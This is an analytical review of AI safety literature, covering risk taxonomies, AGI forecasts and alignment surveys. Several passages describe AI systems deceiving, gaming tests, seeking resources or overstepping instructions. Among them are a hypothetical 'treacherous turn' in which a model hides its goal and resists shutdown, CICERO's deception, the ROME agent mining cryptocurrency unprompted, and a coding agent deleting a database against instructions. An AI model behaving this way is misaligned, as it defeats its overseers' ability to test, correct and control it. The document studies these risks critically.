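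In the AIXI framework, an agent's death counts as a reward of 0. If designers allow only rewards between −1 and 0, no outcome in life is better than death, so the agent will try to destroy itself once it is intelligent enough to work out how. Everitt, Hutter and a co-author proposed using this as a tripwire against superintelligence that arrives too early. The reasoning is sound for AIXI, but we can infer little from it about a system that is not trying to maximise reward over its lifetime.

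The informal method also had the advantage of including sources that a search of academic databases would have missed, such as Christiano's posts on agents that seek a person's approval for their actions. The references include blog posts, forum essays and a browser game about paperclips, and the text cites a private communication.

### Objections to an intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, an AGI improves itself, becomes better at improving itself, and so rapidly surpasses human intelligence. Everitt and colleagues present the case against it using the arguments of Toby Walsh, a computer scientist who argued in 2016 that an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable.

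Walsh objects that whether there is an intelligence explosion may depend on the scale used to measure intelligence, and nobody has settled which scale is right. If a system's score doubles every year, its progress looks explosive, but the logarithm of that score rises by the same amount each year. He also observes that a dog that thought a thousand times faster would still lose at chess, so faster computers need not be smarter. He asks why runaway improvement should begin at human-level intelligence in particular. And he lists several things that could slow or stop improvement, including diminishing returns, a physical limit on intelligence, and problems that are too hard to compute.

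"AGI Safety Literature Review" calls these arguments "far from conclusive" and cites replies to several of them. It answers the question about the human level with Max Tegmark's point that people can redesign their knowledge but not their bodies, while an AGI could redesign both its software and its hardware. If so, something new does begin near the human level, because a system first becomes able to do that redesign there. The review answers the dog argument with Sotala's point that an AGI may have better mental representations, not just more speed, and adds that a computer emulation of a human brain would not have a dog's limits. In reply to the argument that intelligence has a limit, it cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that an AGI might think up to a million times faster than a person and so do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day.

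The last reply is weaker than it looks, because it relies on speed, which the example of the dog calls into question. The reply shows that AGI could be hard to control without becoming much cleverer than people, which matters for safety but does not show that an intelligence explosion would happen. The measurement objection gets no direct reply. Everitt and colleagues nevertheless reach a moderate conclusion. They see little consensus about whether or when AGI will arrive and what will follow, but they call it "a distinct possibility" that AGI will arrive within a few decades and then rapidly surpass human intelligence.

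### Does advanced AI have to be an agent?

Eric Drexler disagreed with an assumption behind most of the literature, that AGI has to be an agent that plans to achieve a goal. He thought AI tools could take over more and more of AI research and development until the whole process was superhumanly intelligent, though no part of it had long-term plans. That might avoid some of the dangers.

The AGI Safety Literature Review cites a counterargument from Bostrom and the essayist Gwern Branwen that even if safe tools are possible, people will want to give them more to do, and competition will push developers to build agents. The review adds that tools might collectively behave like an agent even if none of them is one.

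Drexler's claim was about what is possible, while the reply is about what people will choose to build, so both could be right. People have since made the choices the reply predicted. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes an explosion in the usefulness and popularity of coding agents. Drexler's view had little influence on the review's classification, which includes corrigibility, a problem that would be much less pressing in a world of tools with no long-term goals.

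### Forecasts then and now

Everitt and colleagues report three questionnaire studies of when AGI might arrive. In the first, 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference gave a median estimate of 2045. The second questionnaire went to about 550 people in several groups, whose medians fell between 2040 and 2050. In the third, 352 researchers who had presented at two large machine-learning conferences in 2015 estimated when AI would do every task better than human workers. Their median was 2061, but respondents from Asia expected it more than 30 years earlier than those from North America. Because this regional gap is so wide, readers can learn little from the median about what machine-learning expertise adds.

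The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts, made in April and May, of when AGI will arrive. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all the useful tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, said 2047.

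These dates leave out the 20 per cent chance that it does not happen this century. Including that chance puts the date of even odds about halfway between 2050 and 2065, when 62.5 per cent of the remaining probability has accumulated (0.5 / 0.8).

Other forecasts are much earlier. In February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave on average a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Their definition includes robotics but does not require a system to work independently for long. Kokotajlo and colleagues track a narrower milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

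There is some reason to doubt the panel's later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that both superforecasters and AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. The panel also seems to have underestimated progress in software. Its median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability, but a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the questionnaire had closed. This does not prove that the panel underestimated progress in every occupation, but the two errors would probably have a common cause.

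### Ji and colleagues: a cycle of training and checking

By 2023, surveys of the field could discuss real systems, including chatbots that companies were training by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this technique, people compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot is then rewarded in training for answers that this model rates highly. The 2018 review had covered an early form of the technique in part of a page. Ji, Qiu and colleagues made learning from feedback one of the four main parts of their 2023 survey, *AI Alignment*, which they revised in February 2024 and planned to keep updating.

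*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* defines alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. It divides this aim into four objectives, abbreviated as RICE: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. A robust system works in unfamiliar and hostile conditions. People can understand the reasoning of an interpretable system, and they can direct and correct a controllable one. An ethical system respects society's norms and values.

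"AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey" arranges alignment research as a cycle. "Forward alignment" trains a system to meet a set of requirements and has two parts, learning from feedback and learning under distribution shift. "Backward alignment" checks the result and revises the requirements for the next round. It consists of assurance, which includes safety tests and the study of a model's inner workings, and governance, which covers rules made by governments, companies and others. This checking goes on throughout a system's life, including during training.

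Of the two kinds of training problem, feedback concerns how to judge what a system does in a given situation, and distribution shift concerns whether its good behaviour lasts when the situation changes. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained to collect a coin often ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin when researchers moved it elsewhere. The reward had been correct, but the agent had learned a different goal that fitted the training levels equally well. Ji and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization.

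They offer this division as an improvement on a popular one between outer alignment, whether the specified task matches what the designers want, and inner alignment, whether the system's behaviour matches the specified task. Critics had complained that people understood those terms differently. But Ji and colleagues admit that the new boundary can be vague too. Suppose a chatbot trained to be helpful and harmless gives a detailed but harmful answer. If its training would have scored such an answer badly, it has misgeneralised. If the raters rewarded detail and overlooked harm, it has hacked its reward. The answer looks the same either way, so an investigator would need to examine the ratings to tell which had happened.

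RICE does not divide research into separate categories either, because most research directions serve several of its objectives and the survey marks governance as a main contributor to all four. It works better as a checklist for a finished system. According to its announcement on the forum LessWrong, *AI Alignment* draws mainly on academic references, with some forum posts added. A later questionnaire study took its terms from this survey and the 2018 review.

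### Anwar and colleagues: eighteen challenges

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, start from a particular technology and ask what stands in the way of making it safe. Their 18 challenges fall into three groups:

- Seven concern scientific understanding, such as how a model's abilities change with its size and how it reasons.
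- Six concern methods of development and deployment, including training, testing, interpretability and defence against attack.
- Five are "sociotechnical": whose values to build in, misuse, untrustworthy systems, economic disruption and weak governance.

Each challenge comes with a review of recent work and a set of questions. There are more than 200 questions in all, each meant to take about a dissertation to answer.

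One of the seven scientific challenges is to understand how language models pick up a new task from examples in a prompt, with no change to the model itself. Nobody fully understands this yet, and it matters for safety. If the right prompt can make a model carry out any task, then preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) may be impossible. A 2024 proof showed that a fairly small model can, in principle, approximate any continuous function when given a suitable prompt. But the proof uses hand-built models and unrealistically long prompts, and Anwar and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces anything similar.

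Their criteria are clearer than those of the 2018 review, though they describe no search. They prioritized challenges that are "not speculative", ready for research, and relevant to current and forthcoming models, and they acknowledge that the list is not exhaustive. Their terms are less consistent. They call a system safe if it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned harm, which they say excludes intentional harm, yet one of their longest challenges covers misuse in cyberattacks, warfare and surveillance.

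### What became of the seven clusters

| 2018 cluster | Ji and colleagues | Anwar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Value specification | Learning from feedback; ethicality | Limits of fine-tuning; whose values to encode |
| Reliability | A short passage on theory | No challenge of its own |
| Corrigibility | Part of controllability | No challenge of its own |
| Security | Robustness; adversarial training | Jailbreaks; tampering with training data |
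| Safe learning | Distribution shift | Unpredictable effects of fine-tuning |
| Intelligibility | Interpretability | Tools for explaining model behaviour |
| Societal consequences | Governance | Economic disruption; governance |

Coverage of security and societal consequences grew the most. Two of Anwar and colleagues' 18 challenges concern attacks on language models, and a whole group of challenges concerns effects on society, which only one of the pre-2018 agendas had covered. Value specification remained a topic, but the emphasis changed. In 2018 the main difficulty was getting any human values into a machine, whereas Anwar and colleagues also ask how to choose between the values of people who disagree.

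The later surveys barely cover reliability as the 2018 review understood it. Ji and colleagues give the mathematics of idealised agents a few sentences, and it is not one of the 18 challenges. Most of the less noticed problems also receive little attention. The exception is the interaction of many AI systems, which is one of the 18 challenges and includes questions about whether copies of one model will all fail together or collude. Subagents come up only indirectly, in the worry that a model with access to enough resources might spread copies of itself.

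The later surveys include several new subjects. Both treat evaluation as a major field, whereas the 2018 review had no cluster for testing what a system can do, since there was no AGI to test. The 2018 review covered misuse only in its discussion of policy. The study of how abilities emerge as models grow is also new.

Some of these changes reflect how language models work. A model that learns from existing text does not have to try dangerous actions to find out what they do, so safe exploration seemed less urgent and has no heading in either scheme. It has become relevant again because developers now train agents by trial and error on computers, and the ROME agent tried to mine cryptocurrency during such training. Other changes follow from the selection rules. A preference for problems that are not speculative will tend to exclude anything current systems cannot yet do, including some of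 the failures that the 2018 review was meant to anticipate. Researchers still study corrigibility, and Arb Research matched six agendas to resistance to shutdown in its 2025 catalogue.

### Alignment surveys in 2026

Broad surveys continue to appear. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) lists four, including the one by Ji and colleagues and a 2026 survey by Sun and colleagues. The paper itself covers only work that applies game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to alignment after a model's initial training.

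*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), another specialised survey, treats alignment as a continuing process between people and machines that has to balance the conflicting demands of different groups. This is closer to Ji and colleagues' cycle than to the 2018 question of how to give an AGI the right goals.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) is more open about its choice of literature. It starts from four "seed papers", chosen by the authors' own judgement and because each had more than 1,000 citations, and scores the philosophical positions of 94 influential papers by hand. All four are about training systems on human feedback or making language models helpful and harmless. They are a reasonable place to look for the dominant view of human values in AI research, but a survey that started from them would probably miss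 the mathematics of self-modifying agents.

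## An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks and rival classifications

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) wrote *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* to explain to general readers how a fault in an AI system could grow into a disaster on the scale of a war or a pandemic. The paper discusses human extinction openly, whereas Hendrycks had kept existential risk in the background of the 2021 list of unsolved problems. It is a narrative review meant to cover what could go wrong, whether or not it is likely. Hendrycks and his co-authors say some of the catastrophes are more probable than others and some rule each other out.

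They divide catastrophic risks into four sources, each with its own kind of cause:

- Malicious use has an intentional cause: someone sets out to do large-scale harm with AI.
- The AI race has a structural cause. Competition pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them, although this is in nobody's interest.
- Organisational risks have an accidental cause. They arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organisations that build them.
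- Rogue AIs have an internal cause: the system itself pursues goals that conflict with people's interests.

For each source, the review moves from small real cases to a fictional story of disaster. The real cases date from 2023 or earlier.

### Malicious use

The most detailed example of malicious use is bioterrorism. Some people clearly have the motive. In 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult, who wanted to bring about the end of the world, released poison on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring 5,800. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the skill to create new pathogens, and they report that the price of making DNA to order was halving about every 15 months.

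*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* takes its best evidence that AI could help people develop weapons from a 2022 experiment. Researchers altered a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. But these were only designs, and chemicals do not spread from person to person as viruses do. The paper's evidence for rapid spread comes from the omicron variant of COVID-19, which infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection.

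The connection between these facts is conjecture. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the necessary skills and equipment, and that AI assistants could make this number many times larger. Suppose that one in a million of these people attempted an attack each year. There would be one attack every 33 years on average with 30,000 people, and three a year with three million. This reasoning depends on assistants being able to replace laboratory experience as well as textbook knowledge, and on the newcomers being as likely to attack as today's experts.

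Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, found no credible claims that AI models were suggesting previously unknown routes to biological weapons. This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker may just need help with a known route. In the review's story, an extremist group that has tried for years to engineer a virus succeeds with a leaked bioengineering model, and millions die.

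### The AI race

A "flash war" is a war that automated weapons start and escalate before people can intervene. The name comes from the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and cut the value of US shares by about a trillion dollars in minutes. In the review's story, rival militaries let AI systems retaliate without human approval because they fear a surprise attack. One system falsely detects an attack and strikes back, the other side's systems respond, and the war ends before anyone finds out how it started.

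The Flash Crash is good evidence that automated systems can amplify one another's errors. The review's other main example is from 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. This case shows what militaries would lose by automating his job, but not that they will automate it. Hendrycks and colleagues advise nuclear states to "continue to clarify" that a human will always make the decision to launch, which suggests some already say so.

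Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a rational leader might accept a 10 per cent chance of human extinction to avoid a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. If the gamble removes any chance of defeat, it is worth taking only if extinction is less than about ten times as bad as defeat (0.99/0.10 = 9.9). A leader who expects the enemy to kill everyone in the country might see it that way, but for most wars the argument needs a leader who cares very little about the rest of the world.

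### Organisational risks

Researchers at OpenAI once tried to train a system to write helpful, uplifting text, but they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while tidying the code. Nobody stopped the training overnight, and the system learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare this mishap with much worse ones in other industries. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax because of poor maintenance and a procedural failure, killing at least 66 people. The laboratory faced no significant competition. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that such accidents are normal in complex systems, because nobody can foresee all the ways the parts will interact. AI developers also understand their systems less well than nuclear engineers understand reactors.

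Given these cases, accidents at AI companies are very likely, but the cases do not show how an accident would become a catastrophe. In the review's story, a company's chief risk officer warns that its model is too good at hacking, but the other executives overrule the officer. A later model helps terrorists steal nuclear and biological secrets from a government. Because the disaster depends on terrorists, the story is as much about malicious use as about an accident.

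### Rogue AIs

Hendrycks and colleagues call the mechanisms behind rogue AIs more speculative than the other three sources of risk. They consider goal drift, in which a system's goals change as it adapts to its surroundings, the most speculative mechanism. The evidence for deception is stronger. A robot arm being trained to grasp a ball in view of a camera learned to place its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold the ball. CICERO, Meta's system for playing the board game Diplomacy, misled its allies by withholding its plans.

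The review's story is about a "treacherous turn". An AI system realizes during training that it is being trained and acquires a goal of self-preservation. Its developers test it and correct every fault they find, but this only teaches it to pass the tests. After release, it behaves helpfully until so many people depend on it that shutting it down would be extremely disruptive. It then protects its hardware and pursues its own goal.

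The robot arm shows that training can reward a false appearance of success, but the arm could learn this without any concept of an observer. CICERO deceived people in a game that rewards deceit. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite research on backdoors, which shows that a network can contain harmful behaviour that tests miss. Someone plants the behaviour in that research, whereas in the story it arises by itself and survives further training. The ROME agent's attempt to mine cryptocurrency is a more recent case of an AI system seeking resources unprompted, but it does not show the prolonged concealment that the story requires.

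### How the sources combine

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their four sources of risk interact. In one of their examples, competition leads a company to spend less on information security, its model leaks, and someone with bad intentions uses it. They call the four sources "proximate" causes, but in this example competition leads to harm only through the leak and the misuse.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* treats a failure to stop AI races as the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. The overlap between risks complicates this ranking, since the likelihoods of races and malicious use causing a catastrophe are hard to compare if races often do their damage by making malicious use easier. The paper's practical advice still applies despite this problem. It recommends measures that reduce several risks at once, such as safety regulation, alongside research on controlling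 AI systems.

### Classification by timing and cause

Hendrycks and colleagues took their four kinds of cause from *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015). Yampolskiy, who had also co-written the survey of responses to AGI, classified AI systems by how and when they become dangerous. The four causes and two stages give eight categories, shown here with one of the paper's examples for each.

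| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | An insider sabotages the software | Designers give the system goals at odds with human values | Scientists run a program they found in a signal from space | A system that improves itself develops its own goals |
| After deployment | A hacker reverses the system's objective | The system misunderstands a command | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware | A superhuman system pretends to be harmless, then takes over |

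Yampolskiy's examples of environmental causes are mostly freak events. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a later review by Hendrycks and colleagues, keeps the idea of an environmental cause but applies it to competition between companies and states.

Classifying by cause separates faults that are technically identical. For example, a reversed sign in a system's objective counts as sabotage if a hacker put it there, but as a mistake if a programmer typed it by accident. The distinction matters for prevention, since better passwords stop hackers and better code review catches slips. An alarm for reversed signs would catch the fault in either case.

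Yampolskiy admits that most problems fit several categories, and lists each under the one where it seems most likely to occur. The two stages are also hard to separate for a system that keeps changing itself after release. Even so, Slattery and colleagues later adapted the scheme for the causal half of their repository, partly because it was simple and widely cited.

Yampolskiy thought that deliberately malevolent AI was the most important problem, because someone who builds a dangerous system on purpose can include every other kind of fault. This is a good argument about how bad such a system could be, but it doesn't help much in estimating how often people will build one.

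### Classification by responsibility

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, object that Yampolskiy's scheme presumes a creator with a single intention. If many companies build many systems for different purposes, no such intention may exist. Their own taxonomy covers harm to society as a whole and sorts it by who is accountable. It is a decision tree, in which the first "no" settles the type:

1. Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the AI? If not, the type is "diffusion of responsibility".
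2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it is "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is "willful indifference".
5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If not, it is "criminal weaponization", and if so, "state weaponization".

The taxonomy is exhaustive because every case must end somewhere in the tree. Critch and Russell point out that this alone does not make it useful. For example, sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case.

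Their most original contribution is a category for harms that nobody in particular is responsible for. In one of their stories, companies adopt AI managers because those that refuse cannot match their rivals' prices. Automated firms in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs no people. These firms learned their objectives by imitating business leaders, and they have no commercial reason to protect human life. They gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the web for their basic needs.

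The Flash Crash supports the claim that firms can together cause harm that none of them chose. The idea that an economy could separate completely from human customers is conjecture. Critch and Russell offer the oil and tobacco industries as partial precedents, because people built both and then found them very hard to regulate.

The tree handles misuse poorly because its questions are about the AI's creators. If a terrorist uses a model from a well-meaning company, answering the questions literally leads to "bigger than expected" or "worse than expected", which leaves the terrorist out of the classification. This would not suit a prosecutor, but it may suit a regulator, who can reach the company more easily than the terrorist.

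Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, instead classify scenarios by who, if anyone, intended to kill. They cover only omnicide, the killing of all or nearly all humans, and wrote the paper for people who hear warnings of extinction and ask "But how?" If nobody intended to kill, the omnicide is unintentional. Otherwise, they classify it by whether a state, an institution, individuals or an AI system intended to kill. They borrow a rule from homicide law: if someone means to kill a few people and nearly everyone dies as a result, the whole omnicide counts as intentional.

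Some events fit several of these categories, so Critch and Tsimerman suggest using the first that fits. This prevents double counting, but the order of the list can determine which actor is blamed. In their story of omnicide by an institution, governments attack robotics companies with military force, and one company responds by releasing a lethal pathogen. The governments' attacks probably involved an intent to kill, so the case arguably belongs under states, which come earlier in the list.

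### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) classifies existential risks from AI by speed of onset. On the "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission is minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

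The accumulative hypothesis relies on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A small disturbance spreads through a network, grows through feedback, and may push the whole system past a threshold. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, in which fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, and governments watch everyone. In the story, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A healthy society might manage any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to deal with.

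This classification gives AI ethics and AI safety researchers a common subject, because it treats manipulation and surveillance as part of a possible route to existential catastrophe. The hypothesis concerns existential risk only if the final collapse is permanent. Plenty of evidence shows that disinformation and job losses do harm, and power cuts and market crashes show that failures can spread through a network, but evidence of present harms cannot establish that the collapse would be permanent.

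The speed of an AI catastrophe is largely independent of its cause. The "AI race" category of Hendrycks and colleagues includes both a flash war that lasts minutes and a slow slide into dependence, in which people hand more and more decisions to AI systems and lose the skills to take them back. These need different defences. People have to set limits before a flash war starts, because they will have no time to react during it. They have time to respond to a slow decline, but no single moment forces them to act.

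### Classification by remedy

Google DeepMind's researchers group risks by what would reduce them. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish four areas:

- In misuse, a user instructs the AI to cause harm against the developer's intent.
- In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- In mistakes, the AI causes harm without knowing it, for example by overloading a power line that needs maintenance.
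- Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems. Changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

The *International AI Safety Report* uses a similar division into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

Shah and colleagues state that their risk areas overlap and do not cover everything. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of a company's computers, which is both misalignment and misuse. They advise combining the remedies for both in such cases. By their definitions, misuse and misalignment both involve harm against the developer's intent, so a government's planned use of an AI weapon it built fits neither category.

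The paper covers remedies only for misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues think that ordinary safety engineering can deal with most mistakes, and that structural risks often need new norms or institutions that a developer cannot create alone. Their definition of structural risk is narrower than it looks. It classifies the war in the flash war story as a mistake, even though competition made the war possible, because better safety controls on the one faulty system would have prevented that particular war.

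Grouping by remedy works best when a remedy for one risk does not increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to anyone who wants to do harm. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, and they recommend better governance and measures that limit what AI systems can do. A developer who treats misalignment and misuse separately could therefore make progress on misalignment without reducing the overall risk.

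Chin gives each risk a profile on seven dimensions instead of a single category:

- intent: whether anyone meant the harm;
- competency: whether the model succeeded at something harmful or failed at something useful;
- entity: whether people, AI or both caused it;
- polarity: whether one agent was involved or several;
- linearity: whether the path to harm was direct or involved feedback;
- reach: whether the harm spread beyond those directly involved;
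- order: whether it was a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one.

These dimensions allow 192 profiles (three options for entity and two for each of the others). Chin uses the dimensions to describe six risks. Chin chose three of them, including cyberattacks and sudden loss of control, because AI companies usually test for them. Chin added gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk because they have different profiles and more people now take them seriously.

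The advantage is that each value on a dimension suggests its own precautions. Intentional harm calls for checks on customers, for instance, and feedback effects call for analysis of the whole system. But the profiles can be questionable. Chin gives chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks an "internalized" reach, meaning the harm is mostly limited to those directly involved. That is hard to reconcile with a pandemic, which would mainly kill people uninvolved in the attack.

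### Which scenarios are concrete enough?

All these classifications depend on stories, so it matters how detailed the stories are. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) checked this for loss of control. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They chose works that discuss the implications of future AI progress, then added others that these works cited.

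They then applied three filters. A passage counted as a scenario only if it explained in detail how events led to an outcome or how an AI system could cause one. The scenario also had to match at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control, and 40 did. Only 12 passed the third filter, which required a scenario concrete enough for someone to estimate the economic cost of its outcome, either from published figures for a similar disaster or by a rough calculation.

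Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. Two involve damage to critical infrastructure, two involve engineered pandemics, and the other four involve war, a cyberattack, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. Stix and colleagues used the costs to define three levels. "Deviation" covers harm below about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can eventually contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity. Eight scenarios were bounded and four were strict. None was a deviation, although real incidents of that size have occurred, such as when a coding system deleted a company's database against instructions.

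The last filter tests whether the harm at the end of a scenario can be quantified, which is separate from whether the steps leading to it are plausible. Extinction passes easily because its harm is simple to calculate, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that this may distort the results. They excluded humanity's gradual disempowerment as too uncertain, so their 12 scenarios cannot be used to judge whether sudden or slow disasters are better supported.

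Their graph also looks more precise than the method allows. Its axes are severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop), but they used the same cost estimate for both, so every scenario lies on one diagonal line. The scale is logarithmic, so a $30 billion disaster scores about 71 out of 100, even though extinction, which scores 100 at $550 trillion, costs more than 18,000 times as much.

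### One catastrophe with several causes

The different principles can be tested on an example adapted from Hendrycks and colleagues. A company under pressure from its rivals cuts its security budget, and its model for designing biological molecules leaks. An extremist group uses the model to make a virus that kills hundreds of millions of people.

| Principle | Where the case belongs | Who could have acted |
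|---|---|---|
| Four sources of risk | Malicious use, AI race and organisational risks | The company and governments |
| Timing and cause | On purpose, after deployment | The extremists |
| Accountability of creators | "Bigger than expected", "worse than expected" or "willful indifference", depending on what the company foresaw | The company |
| Intent to kill | Individuals, but only if nearly everyone dies | The extremists |
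| Speed of onset | Neither type, unless earlier harms from AI had already weakened society | Nobody in particular |
| Remedy | Misuse, with a structural element | The developer |
| Seven dimensions | A profile that starts with intentional harm by people | Depends on the dimension |

Schemes whose categories may overlap can record several causes of the same event. Hendrycks and colleagues can count the race, the leak and the attack, and Shah and colleagues can combine remedies. The accumulative hypothesis also allows for many causes, but it puts them all in one category. Yampolskiy's scheme and a literal reading of Critch and Russell's allow only one category per event, so the first leaves out the company's negligence and the second leaves out the extremists.

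Identifying the extremists as the cause is correct but not very useful, since they are the least likely to cooperate. Critch and Russell's scheme is better for prevention because it focuses on a company that could have protected its model. It also distinguishes a company that did not foresee the danger from one that ignored it, which matters for legal liability. Shah and colleagues also focus on the company and suggest specific measures, such as limiting who can access a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

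Competitive pressure is the hardest cause to attribute to any one actor. A company that spent more on security might lose business to one that did not. Shah and colleagues exclude such pressures from their paper, while Hendrycks and colleagues propose regulation and international agreements that would bind all competitors at once. Critch and Russell want institutions that monitor the combined effects of many AI systems, which no single company could do.

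## The AI Risk Repository

By 2024 there were dozens of rival classifications of AI risk, and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland collected them in the AI Risk Repository. This online database contains risks copied from existing taxonomies, with two new taxonomies for sorting them. It first appeared in August 2024, and Slattery and colleagues described it in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026. Its 74 sources include Yampolskiy's pathways to dangerous AI, Critch and Russell's decision tree, the reviews by Everitt and colleagues and by Ji and colleagues, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, and Chin's seven dimensions.

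The group wanted a common reference because writers use the same terms for different risks. Some use "privacy" for the danger that a model leaks its training data, and others use it for freedom from government surveillance. A company that has dealt with leaks may therefore think it has dealt with privacy and overlook surveillance.

### From 17,288 records to 74 documents

The team kept 43 of the 17,288 records it found, added 31 documents that experts recommended later, and copied 1,725 risks from the resulting 74 documents. Its search string had terms for AI and AGI but none for machine learning, algorithms or language models. The search would miss a paper on the harms of algorithms if its abstract never mentioned AI, or a review of AI "safety problems" that never mentioned risk, harm or hazards.

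The two screeners labelled 264 randomly chosen records to train their software. Their rules let them stop once they had read 50 irrelevant records in a row, found four papers they already knew to be relevant, read at least twice as many records as they expected to be relevant, and read more than 10 per cent of the total. Such rules aim to catch 95 per cent of the relevant records. The database search yielded 21 relevant documents, so if the rules met that aim, the screeners missed about one.

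The later additions suggest that the search as a whole missed more than that. Judging by the order of the Repository's list, at least eight of the 31 documents added on expert advice already existed when the team ran its search, including the 2018 review by Everitt and colleagues. The software may not have caused these omissions, because the 95 per cent target applies only to records that the search returned, and an academic index may not include government reports.

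Of the 74 documents, 26 are preprints, 25 are journal articles, 15 are reports and eight are conference papers. All but five appeared after 2020. Twenty-seven documents, the largest group, did not define the type of AI they covered. Thirteen concerned large language models, and four concerned AGI.

### What the exclusions remove

Each exclusion made the work manageable but narrowed its coverage. The team added two of the exclusions after registering its plan.

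| Excluded documents | What drops out of view |
|---|---|
| Book chapters, theses, commentaries, editorials and protocols | Most opinion pieces, including arguments that a risk is exaggerated |
| Documents not in English | Work that researchers and governments publish only in other languages |
| Documents about one sector or place | The details of how AI fails in hospitals, banks or a particular country |
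| Documents about one very specific AI tool | Faults peculiar to a single product |
| Documents that only discuss existing classifications | Criticism and comparison of taxonomies |
| Documents about AI's general impacts that name no specific risks | Broad arguments about AI and society |
| Documents about a single category of risk (added later) | Specialist studies, for example of bias or engineered pandemics |
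| Documents about sources of risk or methods of risk assessment (added later) | Explanations of why risks arise, and ways to measure them |

Excluding single-category documents probably loses the most information, because specialists tend to write about one risk at a time and a general taxonomy may give their subject only one line. But the team did not apply this rule very strictly. The 74 documents include a report solely about risks from interactions among many AI systems, and another document in which the team found only environmental harm. The rule about sources of risk also left room for judgement, since one of the four papers the screeners used to check their search is called *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*.

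The language rule reduced coverage of China less than one might expect, because Chinese researchers publish a lot in English. Among the 20 most cited documents, five have a first author at an institution in mainland China or Hong Kong. None has a first author in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

The review also has a bias that changing its exclusions would not remove. People who doubt that AI is dangerous seldom write taxonomies of its dangers, so a review of taxonomies will rarely include their views.

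### Building a taxonomy by "best fit"

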